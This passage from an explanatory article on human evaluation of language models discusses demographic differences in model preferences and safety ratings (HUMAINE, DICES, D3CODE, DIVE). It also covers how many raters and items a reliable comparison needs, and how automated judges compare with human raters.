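Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter ν describes how readily people call a tie on a given question. If two models are equally good, η is 0 and the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of about 0.22 gives 10 percent ties, and a ν of about 3.7 gives 65 percent.

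Adjustments based on few votes are noisy, so the statistical model uses *partial pooling*. It estimates how much age groups, for example, differ in general, and shrinks each group's adjustment toward zero. The shrinkage is stronger when the groups mostly agree, because one group's unusual result is then probably due to chance. Before it is fitted to any votes, the statistical model assumes that differences are small. A typical adjustment would turn an even contest into one that a language model wins by about 52 to 48, leaving ties aside.

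In the last step, Petrova and colleagues add the average of the group adjustments, weighted by census shares, to each base score. They then use these adjusted scores to calculate how many points each model would get if it were compared once with each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

The model adds the three adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, for example, older Black participants. To see whether this matters, the researchers examined how often each combination of traits led to ties. After allowing for each trait separately, combinations accounted for between 7 and 50 percent of the variation in tie rates. But the differences were small. The largest in the US was 2 percentage points, and in a group of 170, the smallest US combination, chance alone typically moves a 10 percent tie rate by about that much. The largest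 in the UK was 8.5 points, but some UK combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. Tie rates also don't show which language model people preferred, so this is a weak test of whether preferences add up.

### Results by age, ethnicity and politics

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the leading models, many scores were too close to tell apart.

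Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement between groups by averaging how many places each model's rank in a group was above or below its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries. If these ranks are right, the top model depends on the age group, at least in the US.

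The choice of question also affected the rankings, and for some models it mattered more. Magistral Medium ranked second for adapting to the conversation but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3 ranked second on the task but eighth on communication style.

Participants called a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent on the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or people may have had little to judge in the conversations. Sports and cooking were among the most common topics, and conversations about them seldom test a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues recommend using special scenarios to test such qualities. Older people called more ties on the overall winner, 12.5 percent compared with 9.7 percent in the youngest group.

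### Could chance produce the rank shifts?

The 22 strata have between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each. Since 28 models form 378 pairs, each stratum averages only about five to seven comparisons per pair. The software chose pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, so some pairs have more comparisons than average and others fewer.

Ranks based on so little data vary by chance. In a stratum of 2,200 comparisons, each model appears about 157 times, which gives its share of wins a margin of error of about 8 points. Suppose the 28 models' true shares of wins ran in even steps from 35 to 65 percent, so that neighboring models were 1.1 points apart. Even if every group had the same preferences, a ranking based on one stratum's votes would differ from the true ranking by an average of two to three places per model, about as much as the shift HUMAINE reports for age.

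The calculation doesn't show that the age result is due to chance, because its spread of scores is invented and partial pooling removes some of the noise. The strata for ethnicity and politics are about as large as those for age, so chance alone should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for all three. The shift for age was about twice as large as the others, which suggests that age groups really do differ. It is unclear how much of the 2.8 is real, partly because the statistical model shrinks the adjustments for each trait by a different amount.

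A *label-shuffling check* would measure this directly. Prabhakaran and colleagues used one to test agreement within groups, and the same method works for ranks:

1. Calculate the average rank shift with the participants' real ages.
2. Shuffle the age labels among participants in the same country. Everyone keeps their own votes, ethnicity and politics, and anyone who took part more than once gets the same new age each time.
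3. Fit the whole statistical model again and recalculate the rank shift.
4. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.

If only a few of the 1,000 rounds gave a shift of at least 2.8 places, chance would be a poor explanation for the real figure. Most of the 2.8 places would be genuine if shuffled ages typically gave a shift of 0.5, but little of it would be if they typically gave 2.5. The paper reports no such check and gives no intervals for the three rank shifts.

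Even a shift that passed this check might reflect what people talked about rather than what they like, because participants chose their own topics, as they did in PRISM. Petrova and colleagues had a language model sort the conversations by topic, so an analyst could shuffle ages only among people who had discussed the same topic. A shift that still stood out would be harder to attribute to differences in topic.

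Rank shifts also don't show how much groups disagree. In the invented ranking, a model needs to win only about 3 more votes in 100 to climb 2.8 places. The difference in win rates within each age group, with its uncertainty interval, is more useful to a developer choosing between two models.

### Combined traits and safety ratings

HUMAINE has about one comparison per person. The DICES project has hundreds of safety judgments from many of its raters, so researchers can separate a group's tendency from the habits of the individual raters in it. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, using 252 raters and 1,340 conversations from DICES.

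In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States explains the gap. But a single conversation can't show how the groups differ in general, and one very strict rater can influence a small group's average on every conversation.

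The researchers therefore used a *multilevel model*, which in simplified form is

tendency to answer "unsafe" = baseline + rater + conversation + traits

The statistical model has a term for how strict each rater is, a term for how unsafe each conversation seems to raters overall, and terms for ethnicity, gender, age and education. The rater term keeps one strict woman's answers from making women in general look strict.

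Younger raters called more conversations unsafe than older ones. South Asian women did so more often than White raters, and East Asian women did so less often. Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity has strong effects only in combination with other traits.

The paper's own tables don't support the second half of that conclusion. In the version of the model without combinations, South Asian raters were clearly more likely than White raters to answer "unsafe", and East Asian raters were clearly less likely. When combinations are added, the term for an ethnicity describes only college-educated men in the first round of data collection, so a weak result there is compatible with a clear difference across the whole group. The model also has no term for country, although some raters lived in India, so part of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from living there.

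Some of the combinations also include very few people. The study had only ten Indigenous raters in total. According to the paper, Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the interval for that estimate runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

In the same tables, the model accounted for 59 percent of the variation in answers with only the rater and conversation terms, and 60 percent when traits were added. This comparison slightly understates the role of demographics, because a rater's own term already captures the effect of anything about the rater that stays the same, including age and gender. A better measure is how much raters still differ after the model has allowed for their traits. The standard deviation between raters was about 0.85 without traits, 0.90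 with them and 0.81 with combinations of them, though these versions may not cover exactly the same people, since 44 raters did not report their ethnicity. Raters with the same demographic profile therefore differed from one another nearly as much as raters in general.

### Regions, values and images

One objection to these results is that categories such as age and ethnicity are too narrow, and that larger cultural differences would show up between countries. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions to rate how offensive social media comments were. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale, and each of the 4,554 comments in the final dataset had ratings from at least three people per region. This is the larger dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues used to test their group association index.

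Agreement within regions was low (alphas of 0.09 to 0.14) and not much higher than agreement between people in a region and everyone else (0.09 to 0.11). Region matters, as the significant indexes showed, but two people from the same region agreed only slightly more than two people from different regions.

Davani and colleagues also asked participants about their moral values, using 36 statements about care, loyalty, respect for authority and similar matters. An algorithm sorted people with similar answers into six clusters. The most cohesive cluster had an alpha of 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with outsiders, a higher ratio than in any region. In another cluster, members agreed less with each other (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10). People with similar values therefore made similar judgments in some clusters but not in others, and overall the regions were more distinct than the clusters.

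The paper also lists comments that half of the regions labeled offensive and half did not, including one complaining about transgender athletes. Such splits can occur even when the regions don't differ. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, and three people decided each region's label, the eight regions would split four against four 27 percent of the time. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many comments on which earlier raters disagreed. Establishing a cultural difference over a particular comment would require many more than three raters from each region.

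Results for AI-generated images are similar. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE, in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. All three differences were statistically significant, but the age difference is too small to matter and was significant mainly because there were 31,980 ratings. The differences in gender and ethnicity could still affect decisions on borderline images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters judging 450 images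 chosen for possible bias. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters would usually have passed.

### Predicting one person's judgment

Even if women on average rate images as slightly more harmful than men do, a particular woman may not. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the *ecological fallacy*. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership improves predictions of individual judgments. They used 111,780 judgments from 5,002 people about whether online comments were toxic.

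Their basic system had a shared language model that read the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's earlier answers. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 18 to 24. The extra parameters could improve predictions even if group membership was unrelated to people's answers. The researchers therefore built a third version with the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random, which is another form of the label-shuffling check.

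The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and here give equal weight to toxic and nontoxic comments.

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

For raters aged 18 to 24, the score rose by one point with the real groups and by slightly more with the shuffled ones. Without the shuffled version, the one-point rise might have looked like a small benefit from knowing people's age. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant, for these groups or for groups based on education or sexual orientation.

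However, the system had already learned from an average of about 17 judgments by each person. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little once a person's own answers are available, but not whether demographics help predict the judgments of someone new. It also tested one trait at a time, so it could have missed effects of combinations like those Homan and colleagues describe. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and note that group averages can still be a useful starting guess.

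A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), addressed both gaps. The researchers combined five datasets in which a total of 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The safety ratings came from DICES-350. They trained Meta's Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the rater; or all of these together.

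Demographics improved the model's predictions for new texts when the raters were already in its training data. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to that number made no further difference. Demographics hardly helped with raters who were not in the training data.

These two results seem to conflict, since a real link between, say, age and politeness ratings should also help with new raters. The researchers found that the gains were largest for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. This explains the results, because a unique profile identified the individual rater, and the model could use it to recall how that person had rated other texts. Profiles shared by many raters produced no consistent gain.

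This is good evidence that the model learned to recognize individuals, but weaker evidence that demographics don't matter. DICES-350 has only 104 usable raters, some of whom had to be set aside for the test. That leaves few people from whom to learn how, for example, older Latina women with a college degree judge a conversation. All the raters lived in the United States, so the study also couldn't test differences between countries. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite result. Demographics improved their predictions, while identifying numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset and the design of the system may explain the conflict, but they don't resolve it.

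The two sides of this dispute mostly measure different things. DIVE, D3CODE and the work by Homan and colleagues provide good evidence that group averages can differ, usually by modest amounts. The prediction studies don't contradict this, because small differences in averages should make group membership a poor predictor of individual judgments. If 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men call an image harmful, the best guess based on gender is right 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

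HUMAINE is about whether groups would choose different models, and poor predictions of individuals don't count against its result either. As with the library's 52 and 48 percent, a trait that barely helps to predict a vote can still decide a close contest. However, HUMAINE doesn't test whether its rank shifts are larger than chance would produce. Even a convincing shift in ranks would not justify asking a language model to answer "as a woman over 55" and treating its answer as a substitute for asking such a woman.

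If the library is buying one chatbot for everybody, it should record visitors' ages and check whether which chatbot people prefer changes between age groups, even though age is a poor predictor of any one visitor's preference. If it wants the chatbot to adapt its tone to each person, a few of that person's past choices would probably be a much better guide than their age.

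## How many raters and how many items a comparison needs

The library's original 250 judgments are too few to compare age groups, and may be too few to choose a chatbot. If the library can now pay for 1,000, it can collect K judgments on each of N items, as long as N × K = 1,000. For example, it could collect five judgments on each of 200 questions, or 50 on each of 20. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty of Google Research compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A reviewer can ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The first approach gives a better idea of the restaurant as a whole, while the second shows which meals people disagree about.

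### Items, raters and everything else

Suppose raters score one model's answers from 1 to 5 in a crossed design with N items and K raters. The average score would have been a little different with other questions or other raters. Its variance, which measures how much it would move, is

variance of the average = item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

The item variance is large if some questions get much better answers than others, and the rater variance is large if some raters are much stricter than others. The residual covers everything else, including slips and a rater's particular reaction to one item. The design averages over N items, K raters and N × K judgments, so the item variance is divided by N, the rater variance by K and the residual variance by N × K.

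This way of splitting up error, called *generalizability theory*, comes from mental testing. Researchers estimate the variances from a pilot study, then calculate how precise larger designs would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same method for studies in which language models do the rating.

Suppose the library runs a pilot and estimates an item variance of 0.10, a rater variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.15. The table shows how precise a comparison based on 1,000 judgments would be. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

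| Items (N) | Raters (K) | Variance from items | Variance from raters | Residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0040 | 0.00015 | 0.068 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.00015 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0050 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 | 0.074 |

Raters vary much less than items in this example, but with only five raters, they account for 86 percent of the uncertainty. In the best design, the ratio of items to raters equals the ratio of item variance to rater variance, which is 5 to 1 here. This gives about 71 items and 14 raters, with a standard error of 0.055. A design with 50 items and 20 raters is almost as good, so the library doesn't need to know the variances exactly.

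An analyst needs to know which judgments came from the same person. Suppose five raters each judge 200 items. If the analyst treats the 1,000 judgments as coming from 1,000 different raters, they divide the rater variance by 1,000 instead of 5. The standard error then comes out as 0.026 instead of 0.068, and the confidence interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Nobody could find the mistake if the file had no rater identifiers.

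### Comparing two models with the same raters

For the library, the difference between two models matters more than one model's average score. If a strict rater gives A a 3 and B a 2, and a lenient rater gives them a 5 and a 4, A is ahead by one point with both raters. A rater's general strictness cancels out when the same people judge both models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, separates *relative error*, which can change the order of the things being rated, from *absolute error*, which also includes shifts that raise or lower all the scores together.

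Differences in raters' preferences don't average out as items are added. A rater who dislikes A's chatty tone may give it a 2 and B a 4, and will probably do something similar on the next question. Asking that rater 100 more questions only measures one person's dislike more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about automated judges that favor particular systems. Only adding more judges reduces this source of error.

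The variance formula also applies to differences in score. If raters' general preferences for A over B have a variance of 0.01 and the library uses five raters, the standard error can't fall below 0.045 (the square root of 0.01/5), even with 10,000 questions. With 20 raters, the minimum is 0.022.

The library also needs more judgments when the models are closer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) repeatedly draws smaller samples from existing preference data and counts how often a test detects the better model. It relates the results to a standard rule that the required number of judgments grows with the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50 percent, so halving the distance quadruples the number required. If 200 independent judgments are enough to detect a 60 percent preference, a 55 percent preference takes 800, and a 51 percent preference, like the one for Arena's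 top model over the next, takes 20,000. A real study may need more, because repeated judgments by the same people provide less information than independent ones.

### Testing designs on invented models

The formula above is for averages, but many evaluations use other metrics, such as how often a model's answer matches the majority of raters. Researchers have turned to simulation because few of these metrics have a convenient formula and almost no real dataset has enough ratings to try hundreds of combinations of N and K.

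The basic method comes from Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. The models in these simulations are systems that give ratings themselves, such as a program that labels comments as toxic, and the aim is to find out which one is closer to human raters. In outline, the method works like this:

1. For each invented item, decide how a large population would answer, for example 70 percent "toxic", and draw K human ratings from that population. These are the reference ratings.
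2. Draw model A's ratings from the same population, so that A is as close to people as another group of people would be.
3. Draw model B's ratings from a slightly distorted version of the population, so that B is a little worse.
4. Score both models against the reference ratings and record A's lead.
5. Do the same after mixing A's and B's ratings together, which shows how large a lead chance produces when neither model is better.

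The p-value is the proportion of cases in which a chance lead from step 5 exceeds a real lead from step 4. Since A is better by construction, a good design should give a low p-value. This p-value is an average over many imaginary studies, so a single study can still miss the difference even when the p-value is just below 0.05. If the real leads and the chance leads both follow bell curves of the same width, this would happen about a quarter of the time.

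Wein and colleagues fixed N at 1,000 and K at 5, and used the method to compare eight metrics and six ways of resampling. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, then varied N and K for numerical ratings. Even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many metrics. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference in *mean absolute error*, the gap between a model's average rating of an item and people's average rating, averaged over the items.

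The best use of the budget depended on the metric. One alternative to mean absolute error is to count *wins*, the items on which A is closer to the human ratings than B. Suppose A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If another group of raters changes A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so a new item would have been more useful than extra raters for that one. Mean absolute error changes whenever an item's error does, so it benefits more from extra raters.

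### What *Forest vs Tree* found

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues extended the method to categorical ratings, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They fitted their invented populations to real data: 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, the DICES-350 conversations, the offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, and answers to two questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs. They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgments and values of K from 1 to 500.

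The study used four metrics. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. *Total variation* compares how often the model and people give each answer. If 70 percent of people say "toxic", a model that says it 60 percent of the time is closer to them than one that always says it. *Wins* counts the items on which one model has the smaller total variation. *KL divergence* also compares these frequencies, and heavily penalizes a model that rarely gives an answer people often give.

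The table shows the smallest budget that brought the p-value to 0.05 or less, with the best K at that budget in brackets. In these results, model B's answers were a mix of 70 percent population answers and 30 percent random noise.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
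| D3CODE | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, changes of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

On every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 judgments. Total variation needed the fewest overall, always with far more than 10 raters per item, while accuracy usually did best with one or two raters per item.

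Accuracy behaves this way because a majority vote hides noise. For example, 70 percent of people might call a comment toxic. Model A also says "toxic" 70 percent of the time. Model B answers like A but replaces 30 percent of its answers with coin flips, so it says "toxic" 64 percent of the time. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the person 58 percent of the time and B 55.6 percent. With 101 of each, the majority answer is almost certainly "toxic" for people and for both models, so both models match people more than 99 percent of the time. Total variation with 101 ratings can still detect the difference between 70 and 64 percent, at least when averaged over several items.

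Korn and Welty conclude that researchers should add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and add raters if they want to capture the range of opinion. They also say that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough. That is true for total variation, but for accuracy the table mostly supports using one to five.

### Eight comments are too few

The best designs for total variation use very few items. A budget of 1,000 judgments with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 500 with 80 raters per item covers six DICES conversations. The design in the bottom right corner of the table, where the budget and K are both 500, uses a single tweet, which is too little evidence for choosing between two models.

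These designs succeed in the simulation because model B's answers get the same share of random noise on every item, so almost any handful of items will reveal the flaw. The effect varies somewhat because the noise is drawn separately for each item. Real models, however, tend to be worse at particular things. A library chatbot might handle renewals and room bookings perfectly but give bad advice about lost cards, and six questions could easily miss that topic. The simulation therefore probably underestimates how many items a real comparison needs.

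Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise, which they consider important. They also haven't checked their predictions against newly collected ratings, because that would take several datasets with more ratings than are needed in practice, which their lab couldn't afford.

Another limitation is that both models in the simulation predict human ratings, and K is also the number of answers each model gives per item. The library's chatbots write answers that people then judge, so there are no reference ratings to match. Homan and colleagues say the method could be adapted by simulating the ratings that each chatbot's answers receive. Until someone does that for realistic chatbots, 1,000 judgments is at best a rough guide for a choice like the library's.

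### Following raters from item to item

These simulations also draw new ratings for every item, as if nobody had rated more than one. In practice most people rate many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. In May 2026, some of the same researchers published a correction, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Instead of inventing populations, they used a *multi-level bootstrap*, which resamples both the items and the raters of a real dataset. They did this in three ways:

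- **Whole raters.** Draw items and raters separately, and give each rater all of their own judgments on the chosen items. A strict rater then affects the whole new dataset. This needs a crossed design, so the researchers used it on DICES-350.
- **Raters within each item.** Draw the items, then draw raters separately for each one. A strict rater may appear on one item and be missing from the next, so the method ignores raters' habits, as the earlier simulations did.
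- **Batches.** In the toxicity data, the same people rated a batch of 20 comments. The researchers drew batches, then comments within each batch, and then one set of raters for the whole batch.

The table compares results with and without following raters, again with 30 percent noise in model B. Mean absolute error here is calculated on the shares of raters who gave each label.

| Data and metric | What is compared | Raters not followed | Raters followed |
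|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, accuracy | p-value with 5,000 judgments | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES-350, mean absolute error | p-value with 1,000 judgments | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | smallest sufficient budget | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, mean absolute error | smallest sufficient budget | 500 | 1,000 |

Following raters raised the budget needed for the toxicity data fivefold for four of the eight metrics. That figure is imprecise because the researchers tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. If a budget of 250 was too small without following raters and 1,000 was too small with it, the real increase could be between about twofold and tenfold. The best number of raters also rose. For mean absolute error, it went from 40 to 100 on DICES-350 and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

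The increase fits the variance formula, since ignoring who gave each rating is the same mistake that turned 0.068 into 0.026. But its size depends on the simulation's design. Pandita and colleagues used separately drawn groups of real raters to stand in for models A and B, so the comparison includes differences in strictness between those groups. When the same people judge two real models, those differences cancel out, and the increase from ignoring raters' habits may be smaller.

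The number of raters in the original data also affects the results. Each comment in the toxicity data has only five raters, so drawing 100 for a comment uses each person about 20 times. When the researchers cut DICES-350 to five raters, its p-values began to behave like those of the toxicity data. Some of the apparent difference between safety and toxicity ratings may therefore come from how many people the researchers could draw from.

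The same paper shows that a comparison needs many more judgments when model B has a smaller flaw. With 20 percent noise instead of 30, comparing the models by accuracy on DICES-350 took 25,000 judgments when the researchers ignored raters' habits, and even 50,000 were not enough when they took those habits into account. Comparing them by mean absolute error took 2,500. The figure of 1,000 judgments depends on choosing a suitable metric and on B being clearly worse than A.

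### One rater for each translation

A study of real ratings suggests the opposite. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked how Google should spend its budget when professional translators compare machine translation systems. The translators marked each error as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Fifteen systems translated 181 English documents into German, and 13 translated them into Chinese. The same three translators rated every system's version of a given document, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

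The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat of the study would agree with the original. A pair of studies with the same design counts as stable if, wherever the first finds a significant difference between two systems, the second ranks them in the same order. The second study's differences needn't be significant, but a single reversal makes the pair unstable. The *stable ranking probability* is the share of all such pairs that are stable.

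The measure penalizes reversals strictly, but it counts a study too small to detect any significant difference as perfectly stable, because such a study has no findings to contradict. Readers therefore also need to know how many differences a design detects.

Riley and colleagues kept the total number of ratings fixed and compared studies with one rating per translation to studies with two ratings per translation but half as many documents. Using one rating on more documents was consistently more stable for both languages, and they recommend a single rater per item. *Forest vs Tree* suggests the opposite for total variation.

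Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document made an even clearer difference. In the German data, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction, as expected if a rater's strictness cancels out when the same person rates every system. Adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, mainly when different people had rated the versions of a document.

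The best way to divide the work among raters was less clear, because results were more stable with equal shares for German but with very unequal shares for Chinese. The Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so it mattered little which of them did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

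### Why both results can be right

The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because they used different measures. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, which doesn't require an accurate score for each document. *Forest vs Tree* used total variation, which requires an accurate estimate of how people's ratings are split on each item, and one rating can't show whether that split is 70 to 30. When *Forest vs Tree* measured accuracy instead, it also found that one or two raters per item usually worked best.

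There is also a difference between the number of raters per item and the number of raters in the study. They are the same in a crossed design, so more items for the same money mean fewer people. Riley and colleagues had a fixed pool of six or seven translators for each language, and going from two ratings per translation to one didn't make the pool smaller. The library could do something similar with 20 visitors who give 50 scores each. Using the variances from before, and dividing the rater variance by 20 in every row, the standard errors are:

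| How 20 visitors divide 1,000 scores | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 score the same items | 50 | 0.056 |
| Five score each item | 200 | 0.041 |
| One scores each item | 1,000 | 0.035 |

To estimate an average, it's best to give every visitor different questions. If the library could recruit 1,000 visitors to score one question each, the standard error would fall to 0.016, because there would be more visitors as well as more questions.

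The raters differed too, and professional translators with detailed guidelines may disagree less about what counts as an error than members of the public do about what is offensive. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit nonexperts, and they had only three ratings per translation, so they couldn't test larger groups. They cite an older study in which Graham and colleagues needed at least 15 ratings from nonexperts to score each translation accurately.

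With one rating per item, though, the library can't tell which questions divide people. It could split its budget, collecting 500 single votes on different questions and another 500 votes on 20 questions, with 25 visitors judging each. The single votes would help it choose a chatbot. The 25 votes per question would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is small enough to distinguish a near-unanimous question from an even split, but not 60 to 40 from 50 to 50.

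### When three raters reverse the result

Adding raters can also do harm if an analyst combines their labels badly. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classifiers, one that labels every comment offensive and one that labels every comment inoffensive. For 35 percent of the comments in the example, 90 percent of people say the comment is offensive. For the other 65 percent, 30 percent of people do.

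A randomly chosen person agrees with "always offensive" on 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3, or 51 percent, of the comments, so this classifier is slightly better. If a majority vote of three people replaces the single rater, the majority says yes 97.2 percent of the time on comments where 90 percent of people would, but only 21.6 percent of the time where 30 percent would.

| Classifier | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
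|---|---|---|
| Always "offensive" | 51% | 48.1% |
| Always "not offensive" | 49% | 51.9% |

The order has reversed, and a larger panel makes this worse. With a very large panel, the scores would approach 35 and 65 percent. Majority voting counts a 70 percent preference as unanimous, just as it hid 60 of the votes for B in the library's first study.

Resnick and colleagues argue that if people can reasonably disagree, a classifier is useful to the extent that people agree with it. In that case, the analyst should score the classifier against each rater separately and average the scores. Adding raters makes this average more precise, and it introduces the bias only if the analyst first combines their ratings into a majority label.

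If every item has a right answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, the case against majorities is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, raters miss 20 percent of the true positives and wrongly flag 30 percent of the negatives. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time agrees with a single rater on only 74 percent of items, and with the majority of five raters on 88 percent. The larger panel comes closer to the truth, but it doesn't always rank classifiers correctly. Resnick and colleagues construct a case with known right answers in which a single rater ranks two classifiers correctly and a panel of three reverses the order, although the classifiers' scores against the panel differ by only 0.2 percentage points. They recommend finding the right answers for at least some items.

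### How many raters an automated judge is worth

Since agreement among people is the fair benchmark for an automated judge, Resnick and colleagues propose measuring the judge's performance by its *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of human raters whose combined answers would do as well as the judge.

To calculate how many raters an automated judge is worth, the analyst holds back one rater's answer for each item and uses the other raters' answers to predict it. With no other raters, the best prediction is how common each answer is overall. Adding raters usually improves the prediction, though each one tends to help less than the last. The analyst plots the prediction scores against the number of raters and finds where the automated judge's score falls on the curve. The result needn't be a whole number. A judge worth 1.96 raters does as well as a panel that has two raters for 96 percent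 of the items and one for the rest.

The paper applies this to three earlier studies. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often people reported an attack. The curve is almost flat in that region, so both figures are very uncertain. A classifier that predicted whether people would find news reports credible was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person about half the reports would have been as informative. Reddit's votes on images, when used to predict which of two images a person would prefer, were worth only 2.39 raters, though most images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

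These numbers depend on how the analyst combines the human answers. A careful method uses the other items to estimate how much one or two answers reveal about the next rater. A crude method uses only the observed shares, so a single vote for the left image leads to a nearly certain prediction that everyone prefers it. The scoring rule in these examples heavily penalizes misplaced confidence, so the crude method makes the human panel score worse and makes a machine compared with it look better. With the crude method, Reddit's votes appear to be worth 11.41 raters instead of 2.39.

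Rater equivalence also isn't comparable across tasks, because it depends on how much people agree. When people nearly always agree, one person's answer predicts the next person's almost perfectly, so even a very good classifier may be worth less than one rater. A mediocre classifier may be worth several raters on a task where people barely agree, since one person's answer is then a poor predictor of another's.

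Deciding whether an automated judge can replace people may take fewer items than measuring exactly how good it is. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test for making that decision and tries it on 20 datasets, with three human ratings per item. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, so the researchers recommend at least 100. Further items mainly made the test's score more precise, which helps when comparing automated judges with each other.

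A study could also combine many automated judges, but they add much less than the same number of people would. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models whether one sentence follows from another or which explanation is more plausible, and compared the spread of their answers with the spread of many people's answers. On three sets of questions, the 32 models together reproduced the human spread about as well as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A measure of how varied the models' errors were gave higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5 people, but the average answer can be far from the human one even when errors are varied. Because the models share many of their mistakes, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would raise the figure of 2.3 people only to 2.4.

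## How little it takes to change a ranking

Deleting just two votes from an early set of 57,477 Arena votes changes which model comes first. Arena now has more than nine million votes, but a large sample does not guarantee a stable ranking. How worrying this result is depends on how Arena turns votes into a ranking and how much uncertainty its confidence intervals already show.

### Arena's voting as an experiment

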